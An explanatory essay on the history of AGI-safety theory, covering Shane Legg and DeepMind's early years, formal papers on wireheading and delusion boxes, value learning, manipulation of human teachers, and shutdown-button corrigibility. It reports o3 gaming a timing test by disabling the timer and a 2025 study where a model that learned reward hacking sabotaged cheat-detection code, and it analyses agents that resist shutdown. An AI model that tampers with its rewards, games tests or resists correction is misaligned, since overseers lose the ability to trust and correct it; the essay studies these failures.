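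On 31 December 2011 Legg repeated his forecast, a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. Within eight years, he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" that had basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. At the end of 2019 learned systems could do each of these things separately, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, was the nearest match. It was a single network that handled text, images, games and a robot arm, though not sound. An error of about three years is good for a forecast made before the deep learning boom. Legg's defenders on LessWrong suspect that a determined team could have met the deadline.

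Legg's predicted dates have held up better than his reasons for them. The neural networks that became dominant in the 2020s owed little to any new understanding of the brain. They do owe something to prediction, and Legg told Patel that language models fit the picture in his thesis. AIXI is a superb predictor with search and reward added, so a machine that predicts text extremely well has already solved much of the problem. This argument makes sense, but it is easier to make in hindsight, and his 2009 forecast had put much more emphasis on neuroscience.

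### Thiel, Tallinn and Atari

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. The following year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. The company's stated mission was to solve intelligence by building AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems.

DeepMind's founders got their first funding through the AI risk community. Accounts of this draw on *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby 2026), a biography of Hassabis written with unusual access to him and his company. According to *Book Review*, a reader's account of the biography, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who put money into DeepMind in 2010. Tallinn also invested early.

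Thiel had liked the investment partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI. According to *Book review*, another summary of Mallaby's book, he was unwilling to invest more by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer reasonably finds it bizarre to call the company "too mainstream" in 2012.

In the 2011 interview Legg had said that AGI would be close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it learned between them. DeepMind started with the games, and in December 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the company described a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. A deep network took the last few frames as input and estimated, for each possible joystick move, how many points would eventually follow. After each move the program compared its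 estimate with the points it had just received plus its best estimate for the next position, and adjusted the network's weights to shrink the difference. It also stored past moves and kept training on random samples of them, which made learning more stable.

The program beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games the team tried, and a skilled human player on three. A larger study, with Legg among its authors, followed in *Nature* in February 2015. Using the same network design and settings for every game, the system reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It was fully a trained system, but it met only half of Legg's condition, because the team trained a new network from scratch for each game.

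Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Superintelligence FAQ* puts the price at $400 million and says DeepMind made the sale conditional on Google promising to set up an AI ethics board. Mallaby portrays Hassabis as unenthusiastic about Google but tired of raising money. Newspapers covering the sale quoted Legg's LessWrong interview about extinction. On LessWrong, some people credited Legg and Tallinn with bringing the safety argument to Google's leadership, while others doubted that a board could bind a company with so many lawyers. Google did not name the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it did anything. Although the condition was not research, it shows that the founders cared about the risk when they had bargaining power, which most AI companies in 2014 could not claim.

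### Safety research at DeepMind before 2016

Legg told Patel that DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group and had published on the subject for many years. He said its first safety hire came in "2013 or so", about three years after the company began. The new researcher, who had already published on AGI safety, agreed to work on it only part-time, because giving up capabilities work might harm his career. The group can therefore hardly have been more than Legg and whoever else had time in its first few years. DeepMind's best-known early safety paper, a mostly theoretical work on agents that do not learn to resist being switched off, came out in 2016. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of FHI.

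In these years DeepMind published landmark results in deep reinforcement learning but very little on how to make such systems safe. Legg's own work had the same gap. His formal work was about idealised agents, his practical work was about capabilities, and he made his case about AI's dangers in talks, blog comments and interviews. He was paying attention to deep learning, but his history is consistent with the criticism that AI risk thinkers failed to study the safety of real neural networks.

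Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, and Legg said it was hard to judge. He thought the company had sped up capabilities, perhaps only a bit, and had made AGI safety more respectable. In 2008 another commenter had told him there was no point in reaching AGI faster without knowing that the outcome would be good. Given Legg's later assessment, that objection looks stronger than he allowed at the time, although rivals might have built the same systems soon afterwards.

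By 2023 Legg was leading the safety team at Google DeepMind and had become fairly optimistic. He still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and told TIME there was a 70% chance that the problem of making it behave as intended would be solved by then. He proposed giving an AI a good understanding of the world and of ethics, having it reason explicitly about each important decision, and having people check the reasoning. Patel repeatedly objected that a machine can understand an ethical system without following it. Yudkowsky had said much the same to Hibbard in 2006. Legg answered that people would have to specify the principles and then keep checking.

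Legg's remarks suggest that he was unusual. In 2009 he said he knew "very few people" who followed neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing power together. But he added that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence online and kept the term out of their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks. He also told Patel that he had been talking about AGI safety on and off since about 2005 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. A search of papers and forum posts would not find conversations like these, so it will miss some of the people who, like Legg, took both machine learning and its dangers seriously.

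## Reinforcement-learning agents that tamper with their own rewards, 2011 to 2015

In Hutter's mathematics, nothing AIXI does can interfere with the channel that carries its rewards. A real machine has no such protection, because its reward is a number stored in hardware that is part of the world the machine acts on. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what an agent like AIXI would do if it could change its own inputs. Ring worked at IDSIA, the Lugano institute where Legg had done his PhD, and Orseau worked in Paris.

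The usual name for such behaviour, wireheading, comes from experiments on rats. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey accepted by a journal in 2013, describes how James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the reward areas of rats' brains in the 1950s and let the animals switch on the current with a lever. The rats pressed it without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and ignored food and sleep until they died. Yampolskiy knew of only two cases in machines, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries and improve its own rules. In the first, a rule only found highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. In the second, which happened on some nights, Eurisko came to rate making no errors as highly as making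 discoveries, and then did nothing until morning.

Yudkowsky had argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to LessWrong's article on the subject. His argument was informal and concerned one agent, while Ring and Orseau modeled the possibility mathematically and compared several agents.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), started from a general agent that chooses actions much as AIXI does. Its history $h$ is everything it has done and observed so far. It gives each possible next action $a$ a value, and takes the action with the highest:

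$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

In the first line, the agent averages the values of the histories that could result from each possible observation $o$ after the action, using the probabilities it assigns them through the function $\rho$. In the second line, the value of a history is the utility $u$ of the present step, multiplied by a weight $w$ that sets how much each step counts, plus the value of the best action available next. Each line refers to the other, so the calculation runs forward through all possible futures.

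Changing $u$ and $w$ gives different agents, and Ring and Orseau compared four of them.

| Agent | What it gets utility from | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that its goal is met, once only | Each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next input | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
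| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many possible environments as it can | Only the moment a fixed number of steps ahead |

They then placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Each action now has two parts. One goes to the world as before, and the other is a small program that the box runs on the returning observation before the agent receives it. At first this program leaves observations unchanged. The agent isn't told that the box exists, but they assume it has explored enough to be fairly sure.

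The reinforcement learner's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 a step, that getting the box running takes one unrewarded step, and that the agent looks ten steps ahead. Honest work would earn 6, while the box would earn 9 over the nine remaining steps, so the agent uses the box. Honest work earns more only if the agent looks no more than two steps ahead, because over three steps it earns 1.8 and the box earns 2.

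An agent that isn't certain about the box has to weigh the chance of being wrong. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. In Ring and Orseau's version the box costs nothing to enter, so using it is worth more than $P \times 1$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P) \times 1$, since a world without a box could at best pay 1. The agent must be using the box by the time the first quantity is larger than the second, which happens when

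$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.6, this is about 71%. This limit is cautious, and an agent may start much earlier. In the ten-step example, a failed attempt wastes only one step and leaves nine at 0.6, or 5.4 in all. Trying the box is then worth $9P + 5.4(1-P)$, which is more than 6 when $P$ is above one in six.

The goal-seeker also uses the box, because its goal is defined by what it observes. In Ring and Orseau's formula, each step taken to reach the goal halves its value. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, the agent saves seven steps by faking them, so it will use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is above $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeker programs the box to show it something perfectly predictable, so it never has to make sense of the complicated world outside.

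The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from the box, because it learns only from observations it could not have predicted and it already knows what it told the box to show. Using the box all the time would prevent it from ruling out possible environments, so it keeps observing the real world.

Ring and Orseau compared the reinforcement learner to a drug user, but one that can still reason and still receives other information about the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations entirely, so they blind themselves, which Ring and Orseau thought was closer to what people on drugs do. They were careful not to overstate what they had proved, calling their results "statements" supported by "arguments". Their statement about the knowledge-seeker applies to a version that already knows which environment it is in.

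### Why a deluded agent protects itself

So far the agent can use the box without risk, because nothing can harm it. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's own program into the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. They also defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its program is the original and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau then considered a special case in which the only possible change to the reinforcement learner's program is its replacement by a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to report 0. As long as the original program is running, it sets the box to report 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact. This is also the survival agent's utility function, so the two agents should behave identically. From this case, they concluded more generally that under reasonable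 circumstances a reinforcement learner with access to a delusion box acts like an agent whose only task is to survive.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example will be switched off after its fourth step. An agent using the box would finish with 3 instead of 9, so it would gain 6 by preventing this. An honest worker would also lose reward, finishing with 2.4 instead of 6. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep running with or without the box, and Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that almost any goal would produce one. But an honest agent that stays on at least does some work. The deluded agent has already fixed its reward at the maximum, so only whether it keeps running can still affect its total.

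Ring and Orseau mentioned that the goal-seeker might hide, negotiate, or eliminate threats to find a safe place to use the box undisturbed. They did not explore what eliminating threats would mean for people nearby, and the paper is mostly about machines that fail to do their jobs. But it contains the main parts of an argument for catastrophe, because the owners of a useless machine are the people most likely to switch it off, which would make them a threat to its use of the box.

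The knowledge-seeker also avoids having its program overwritten, because it needs its intelligence to keep learning. Survival alone doesn't satisfy it, so it still has to explore. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This seems too hopeful. The agent behaves as its designers intended only in that it seeks knowledge, and nothing in its utility function would stop it from experimenting on people. It would also be hard to put to work. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, presented it as a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher, which leaves its owners without a reward signal to steer it.

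### The companion paper and the prize

Orseau and Ring also wrote a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, in which the environment can read the agent's program but only the agent can change it. In their main thought experiment, the "Simpleton Gambit", the environment offers the agent a huge reward if it turns itself into a simpleton that can only repeat a default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility accepts because no other option gives as much reward. If the agent is mistaken about the offer, it has given up its intelligence for almost nothing. According to Yampolskiy's summary of the results, the goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will modify themselves under this kind of pressure, while the survival agent never will.

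The two papers together won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize, worth $1,000, at that August's conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California. On its *Prizes* page, the AGI Conference praises them for helping to connect the abstract theory of general intelligence with building and deploying such systems. Tom Everitt, then a student at Stockholm University, won a travel prize at the same conference and later did much of the work that followed from these papers.

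### Hibbard's reply

Bill Hibbard, whose proposal to reward machines for human happiness Yudkowsky had attacked, thought the problem was defining utility over observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed defining it over the agent's learned model of the world instead. The agent first spends a long training period learning how its environment behaves. It then looks for the part of its model that fits its designers' written description of what they want. From then on, its utility depends on what the model implies about that part of the world, whatever its sensors show.

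In one of his examples, the environment contains a hidden switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its position for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent observes the switch through a sensor and predicts its next position at every step. It also has a delusion box, which lets it make the sensor show anything.

Hibbard's agent gets utility when its guess matches the *switch*, as represented in its model. Without using the box, it can be sure of the answer on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it leaves the box on, it can no longer see the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it doesn't use the box. If the agent instead got utility when its guess matched the *sensor*, it should use the box to make the sensor agree with every guess, and it would score 1 at every step.

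In the other example, the agent has to infer a variable that it never observes directly from two that it does. At each step, the environment has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern, so old observations gradually become useless and the agent has to keep watching. Hibbard thought the general reason such agents avoid delusion is that they need accurate estimates of the world to get high utility, and the box makes those estimates worse.

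He noted an exception for an agent that has already learned a perfectly predictable environment. It has nothing more to gain from observing, so it no longer has a reason to protect its view of the world, though it has no motive to delude itself either. He also proved that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function, provided that nothing else can tamper with its program. The agent judges the change by its present utility function, and a future self with different aims would usually do worse by that standard.

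As Hibbard pointed out, his reply does not refute Ring and Orseau, because their results cover only agents whose utility depends on observations alone. It does show that not every agent that maximises something must wirehead. The remaining question is whether anyone could build the kind of agent he described.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note from April 2013, Hibbard accepted that his agent needs an accurate model, but replied that agents with bad models would fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. He also used his own motives as an example. He would not become a methamphetamine addict, because he valued his health and his wife and could foresee that addiction would make him stop valuing them.

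The pistol example is a good answer to worries about gross errors, but it is less helpful when the model is excellent and the designers' description picks out the wrong thing in it. One of Hibbard's examples was a utility function that gives 1 when "John Smith is healthy". The agent has to find John Smith in its model, and then find his health. Hibbard admitted that a description might match nothing, or several things at once, but he expected designers to know enough about the world to avoid this. He had shown similar confidence in his 2006 dispute with Yudkowsky. The models in his toy examples have a few variables with clear meanings, but a designer would have trouble finding John Smith in a neural network.

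### Yampolskiy's survey and MIRI's use of the model

Yampolskiy's survey concluded that wireheading was still unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines, although many people thought such machines would choose not to wirehead. Lenat had dealt with the problem in Eurisko by moving the code that scored its rules to where the program could not change it. Yampolskiy thought this would work for early systems, but expected a superintelligence to break the protection, get someone else to break it, or put pressure on its designers. He also doubted that resetting the reward function at intervals would work, because the agent could tamper with it again each time. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had suggested making an agent indifferent to particular events, including changes to its own goals, but Yampolskiy feared the agent could get round this through other people or indirect actions.

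The survey is useful mainly as a record of how many people had thought about the problem by 2013. Its discussion is brief, and it wrongly describes the delusion box as a way for the agent to modify its code, when the box modifies the agent's inputs. Yampolskiy saw promise in agents like Hibbard's, whose utility depends on the state of the world.

The MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Soares also used this work in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (2014), which took a model similar to Orseau and Ring's and asked how a self-improving agent could reason about its own future behaviour. Their agents approve a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof about it. An agent that can prove too little about itself will reject changes that are obviously good, but allowing it to prove too much makes its proof system inconsistent.

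### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

By 2016 Everitt had moved to the Australian National University, where Hutter was a professor. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), which he wrote there with Hutter and two colleagues, grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI supported. The paper distinguished two things that people often call wireheading. An agent can corrupt the evidence that reaches it, as with the delusion box, or it can change its own goals.

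Their example of the second is a chess program, meant to win games, that finds a bug in the text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time, so the replacement looks perfect. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep choosing moves as it does now, so the change doesn't affect its calculations and it may damage itself by accident.

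A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and foresees that changing itself would change how it acts. It does not exploit the bug, because an agent that gets full utility whatever happens will play bad chess. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. This is stronger than Hibbard's result, which showed only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged.

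But the realistic agent keeps whatever goal it starts with. If its designers try to correct a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist them for the same reason that it ignored the bug. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that the agent appears to have won. Everitt and Hutter took up that problem in a separate paper.

### True reward and observed reward

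Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into two parts. In their chess example, a judge looks at the real state of the world, $s$, and issues a true reward according to the correct utility function $u^*$. The agent never sees this. It sees an observed reward, which has passed through a delusion function $d_s$:

$$\check r = u^*(s), \qquad r = d_s(\check r)$$

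If the sensors are working normally, $d_s$ changes nothing and the observed reward $r$ equals the true reward. If the agent has rigged its sensors to report a win, $d_s$ turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises $r$, so it will rig its sensors if it can.

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep reward as a convenient way to control a machine. Their agent treats the observed reward as evidence about the correct utility function and tries to do well according to that function. In 2011, Daniel Dewey had proposed learning the utility function from evidence. But an agent can still rig the evidence to point towards a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

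They showed this with two possible utility functions. Losing at chess is worth −1 under the first, which is the correct one, and +1 under the second, while a neutral result is worth 0 under both. The agent gives the first a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3. If it deliberately loses and rigs its sensors to report a reward of 1, it expects to become certain that the second function is correct, because only that function gives 1 for a loss. Judged by that function, the plan is worth 1 and a neutral result is worth 0, so the agent chooses to lose.

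The remedy is a restriction on which actions the agent may take. It has one set of beliefs about what reward it will observe, and another about what reward the correct utility function would give. For an honest action these should agree. For the rigged loss they don't, since the agent is certain that it will observe a 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves one. The restriction rules out every action for which the two sets of beliefs differ. The agent must then judge a loss by its original probabilities:

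$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

This is worse than 0, so the agent no longer chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter proved in general that the restricted agent gains nothing by manipulating its reward. The designer doesn't need to list the forbidden kinds of tampering or find them in the agent's model, which makes the method more practical than Hibbard's for a system whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

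They also found a gap in the argument for utility functions over states of the world. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so such a function can still assign maximum utility to a state in which the agent has rigged a sensor. An agent of Hibbard's kind is safe only if its utility depends on the world outside its sensors. Hibbard told them privately, however, that his functions differed in spirit from the ones they had analysed.

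Everitt and Hutter tested the method in a simulated toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five real situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse it, always report −3 or always report 3. The ordinary reinforcement learner always went to a state where the sensor reported 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

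The experiment checked the algebra more than it tested a learning system. The agents could move to any state, and the restricted one learned what it needed from two states that the experimenters had marked as honest. The theory covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is honest, and how to guarantee this for a realistic agent was an open question. Everitt and Hutter called their results a tentative starting point. Later work studied similar agents. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) started with AIXI, gradually embedded it in its environment, and classified the ways the resulting agents could wirehead.

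None of these papers trained a neural network. But by 2016 Everitt and colleagues had neural networks in mind, and hoped that their conclusions would guide work on systems like DeepMind's Atari and Go programs. Orseau was working at DeepMind by 2016 and Everitt by 2018, and Hutter joined in 2019. In a June 2018 report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter compared their ideal agents with agents based on neural networks. They suggested that the possible settings of a network's weights are roughly like a set of hypotheses, some of which training favours over others. But networks update on new data much less perfectly than the ideal agents do, and Everitt and Hutter warned readers not to over-interpret the theory when thinking about practical agents.

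### Reward tampering in trained models

By 2025 people could compare the theory with trained models that tampered with their tests. In June of that year METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, described several cases from OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 had to write code that performed a calculation as fast as possible. Its code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the software needed to time it properly. When METR asked the model ten times whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

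In Everitt and Hutter's terms, fast code would have earned the true reward, the score was the observed reward, and interfering with the timer changed the delusion function. The case strongly supports the theory's central prediction, since a capable system that could reach the timer interfered with it, although it could tell that this wasn't the point of the task.

Ring and Orseau's explanation fits o3's behavior less well. Their agent tampers because it calculates that doing so will bring more reward over the steps ahead. METR was only testing o3, and the model did not receive its score as a reward. More likely, similar tricks had earned reward during training and the model had learned to use them. It also cheated on one task and finished, which is very different from withdrawing into a delusion box and guarding the power supply.

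Anthropic reported a related experiment in November 2025. Its researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the test program quit early with a signal that meant success. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, even though the model still cheated. Ring and Orseau's 2011 theory does not explain this result, because its agents have a fixed utility function, and training that rewards the same tricks could not give them different aims depending on how someone described the task.

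## Papers on agents that learn what to value, 2011 to 2015

At the August 2011 conference where Ring and Orseau won their prize, Daniel Dewey, later a researcher at FHI, proposed a way to avoid reward tampering. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), he started from the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would repeatedly improve itself, and that people's welfare would then depend on its goals. He argued that a reinforcement learner in the real world can only have the goal of maximising its expected reward, which is not what anyone wants from it. If an owner rewards a household robot for tidying, the robot tidies because that is currently the best way to get rewards, and it will stop when it finds a better one.

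Dewey's alternative was an agent that doesn't know its utility function at the start and learns about it from experience. The designers supply a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence for each. The agent then chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, past and future. The agent scores each history by every candidate $U$, weights each score by the probability that $U$ is the right one, and adds up the weighted scores. It then averages these totals over the histories that could follow from the action. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the weights are the probabilities the agent would hold if that future came about, not the ones it holds now.

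Suppose the robot finds old papers in the attic. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to a utility function under which its owner wants the space, and 0.3 to one under which the owner treasures the papers. Throwing the papers out (action A) has a utility of 10 under the first function and −20 under the second. Boxing them (action B) has a utility of 4 under both.

$$A: \; 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 1 \qquad B: \; 0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 4 = 4$$

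So the robot boxes the papers. If the owner then complains about the clutter and the probability of the first function rises to 0.95, throwing the papers out is worth $9.5 - 1 = 8.5$, and the robot does that instead. The two actions are equally good at a probability of 0.8.

The robot no longer seeks reward for its own sake, but its designers must now make sure that the right utility function is among the candidates and write the rule that turns a complaint about clutter into a probability. Dewey showed what an agent could do with such a rule but did not explain how to write one. His agent is an idealised learner in the style of AIXI, since it considers every possible future, and he did not train anything.

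A reader noticed the distance from working AI before the conference. In April 2011 Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of a draft on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Curt Welch replied by asking how anyone could write a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without using the term or citing the field's work. The draft's abstract described designs "based on AIXI", but the published abstract mentions reinforcement learning, so somebody may have passed the complaint on.

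Others took Dewey's argument as a reason to leave reinforcement learning out. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written for the Singularity Institute in 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm explained in a footnote that by an advanced AI they meant a future design with a utility function over states of the world, not "today's reinforcement learning agents". A reinforcement learning agent might wirehead, they wrote, and might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. This comes close to the dismissal that critics complain of, although Muehlhauser and Helm gave reasons and had read the theoretical work.

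Dewey then returned to reinforcement learning. His *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* appeared in *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a collection of papers from a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The principle is that as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the right behaviour becomes more important and more difficult. A program that can only move chess pieces has few ways to earn a reward for winning without actually winning, but one that can also send emails and edit files has many more. The paper offers notation and preliminary results but no experiments. Unlike the value learner, the principle concerns machines that people were likely to build.

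### Why an agent might not want to ask

Dewey's agent usually expects to do better by learning more about its values. If the robot can ask a question that settles what its owner wants, it expects to throw the papers out with probability 0.7 and box them with probability 0.3, which gives an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$. Without asking, it can expect only 4. But if the robot can provoke its owner into complaining about clutter, and its rule for evidence treats a provoked complaint like any other, its expected value is 8.5 whatever the owner wants.

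Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out when an agent that learns its values from people has a motive to manipulate their answers. He thought a capable agent could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask leading questions. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

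Armstrong's main example, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent that gives even odds to two theories of what is good, cake and death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which theory is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which are worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ by its present values. If it asks, it will bake a cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. A badly designed agent judges both of these results by its present values. The cake is then worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, an average of 1, so the agent prefers not to ask. In Dewey's formula, the agent judges each result by the values it would have after the answer. Asking is then worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, so the agent asks. Armstrong warned that the mistake is easy to make because the two formulas differ by one small term, and he said that some papers,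 including Dewey's, mixed them.

The better formula also fails if the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake". It prefers not to ask, because asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant lets it go on valuing deaths at 1.5. If cakes were the easy option, it would strongly prefer to ask, and would give up some utility to make sure that someone said "cake".

Armstrong's remedy was a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics". An ordinary Bayesian who knows that tomorrow's evidence will raise a probability should raise it today. Similarly, an agent that knows it will be told "cake" should value cake already, so it gains nothing by not asking. He found that the rule has to hold for every fact as well as overall. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, does not yet know which is harder to make, and expects to hear that the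 harder one is right. Its overall odds stay even because either could be the harder one, but the answer would still cut its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it would avoid asking.

An agent that satisfied the full rule would have no motive to manipulate its teachers. But Armstrong did not know how to build one, and he suspected that the rule might be too strong to be useful. He offered a cruder method that makes an agent indifferent to having its values changed. When a signal tells the agent to switch from utility function $u$ to $v$, its new utility becomes

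$$v - E(v \mid \text{switched}) + E(u \mid \text{not switched})$$

If the agent expects 50 from pursuing $u$ and would expect 20 from pursuing $v$, it gets $20 - 20 + 50 = 50$ after the switch, the same as before. It therefore has no reason to resist the signal or to seek it. However, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though he admitted it might be undesirable.

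He assumes his agents are Bayesian, and the paper contains theorems and small examples but no trained system. It also leaves open how to get the agent to end up with values that are good for people, which Armstrong considered the much bigger part of the problem.

### The shutdown button

Armstrong had first proposed indifference in 2010, to stop an AI from protecting itself against an off switch. *Utility indifference* credits his report with the first technical proposal for any part of the problem of making agents corrigible, meaning willing to let their operators correct them or turn them off, but judges that the proposal did not work. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, examined why the problem is so hard.

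They did not think that uncertainty about values was enough. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The programmers plan to show that they are dissatisfied if anything goes wrong. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off. The programmers' mistake was to fix inner satisfaction as the goal, and the agent is uncertain only about what produces it.

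They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because an agent that gains from misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalties did not cover. They compared adding them to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button, but it should neither prevent them from pressing it nor cause them to. It should build other machines only if those also obey the button. In all other respects it should pursue its normal goal.

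The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 100 and there is an even chance that the programmers will press. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent expects 50 from leaving the button alone. If disabling the button would lower its utility by only 10, it expects 90 from doing so, and it disables the button. If shutting down is worth 200, the agent expects 150 from behaving normally and 200 from making sure that somebody presses, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 100 removes both motives, but if the agent then wins the lottery and can do far more with its time, normal work becomes worth more than shutdown and the agent again has a reason to resist.

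Utility indifference keeps the two cases equal by adjusting the value of shutdown as the agent goes along. If $U_N$ is the normal utility function and $U_S$ the one that rewards shutting down, the agent gets $U_N$ when nobody presses the button and $U_S + f$ when somebody does, where

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

for its first action $a$. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when told to, and will not pay anything merely to change the chance of being told. Before the button is pressed it acts exactly like an agent with the normal goal that believes nobody will press it.

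That last property causes two failures. In the first, the agent is about to write software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machinery obey the button would reduce the agent's normal utility from 100 to 99. If the agent leaves this out and somebody presses the button, the machines will keep running, and $U_S$ is −1,000 instead of 0. But $f$ then rises from 99 to 1,100, so the agent gets 100 even if it fails to shut down properly, compared with 99 for writing the safer software. It therefore won't give up any normal utility to keep the button working.

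The second failure involves a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, and since $f$ makes being shut down worth as much as that case, the agent would expect 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. An agent that could not reach the button might arrange to do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that its operators would press the button.

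Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open". They thought treating hypothetical cases differently might fix the second failure, but they were less hopeful about the first, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also pointed out that nobody had defined what shutting down means for a machine that is partway through constructing a building, where stopping the cranes at once might hurt people.

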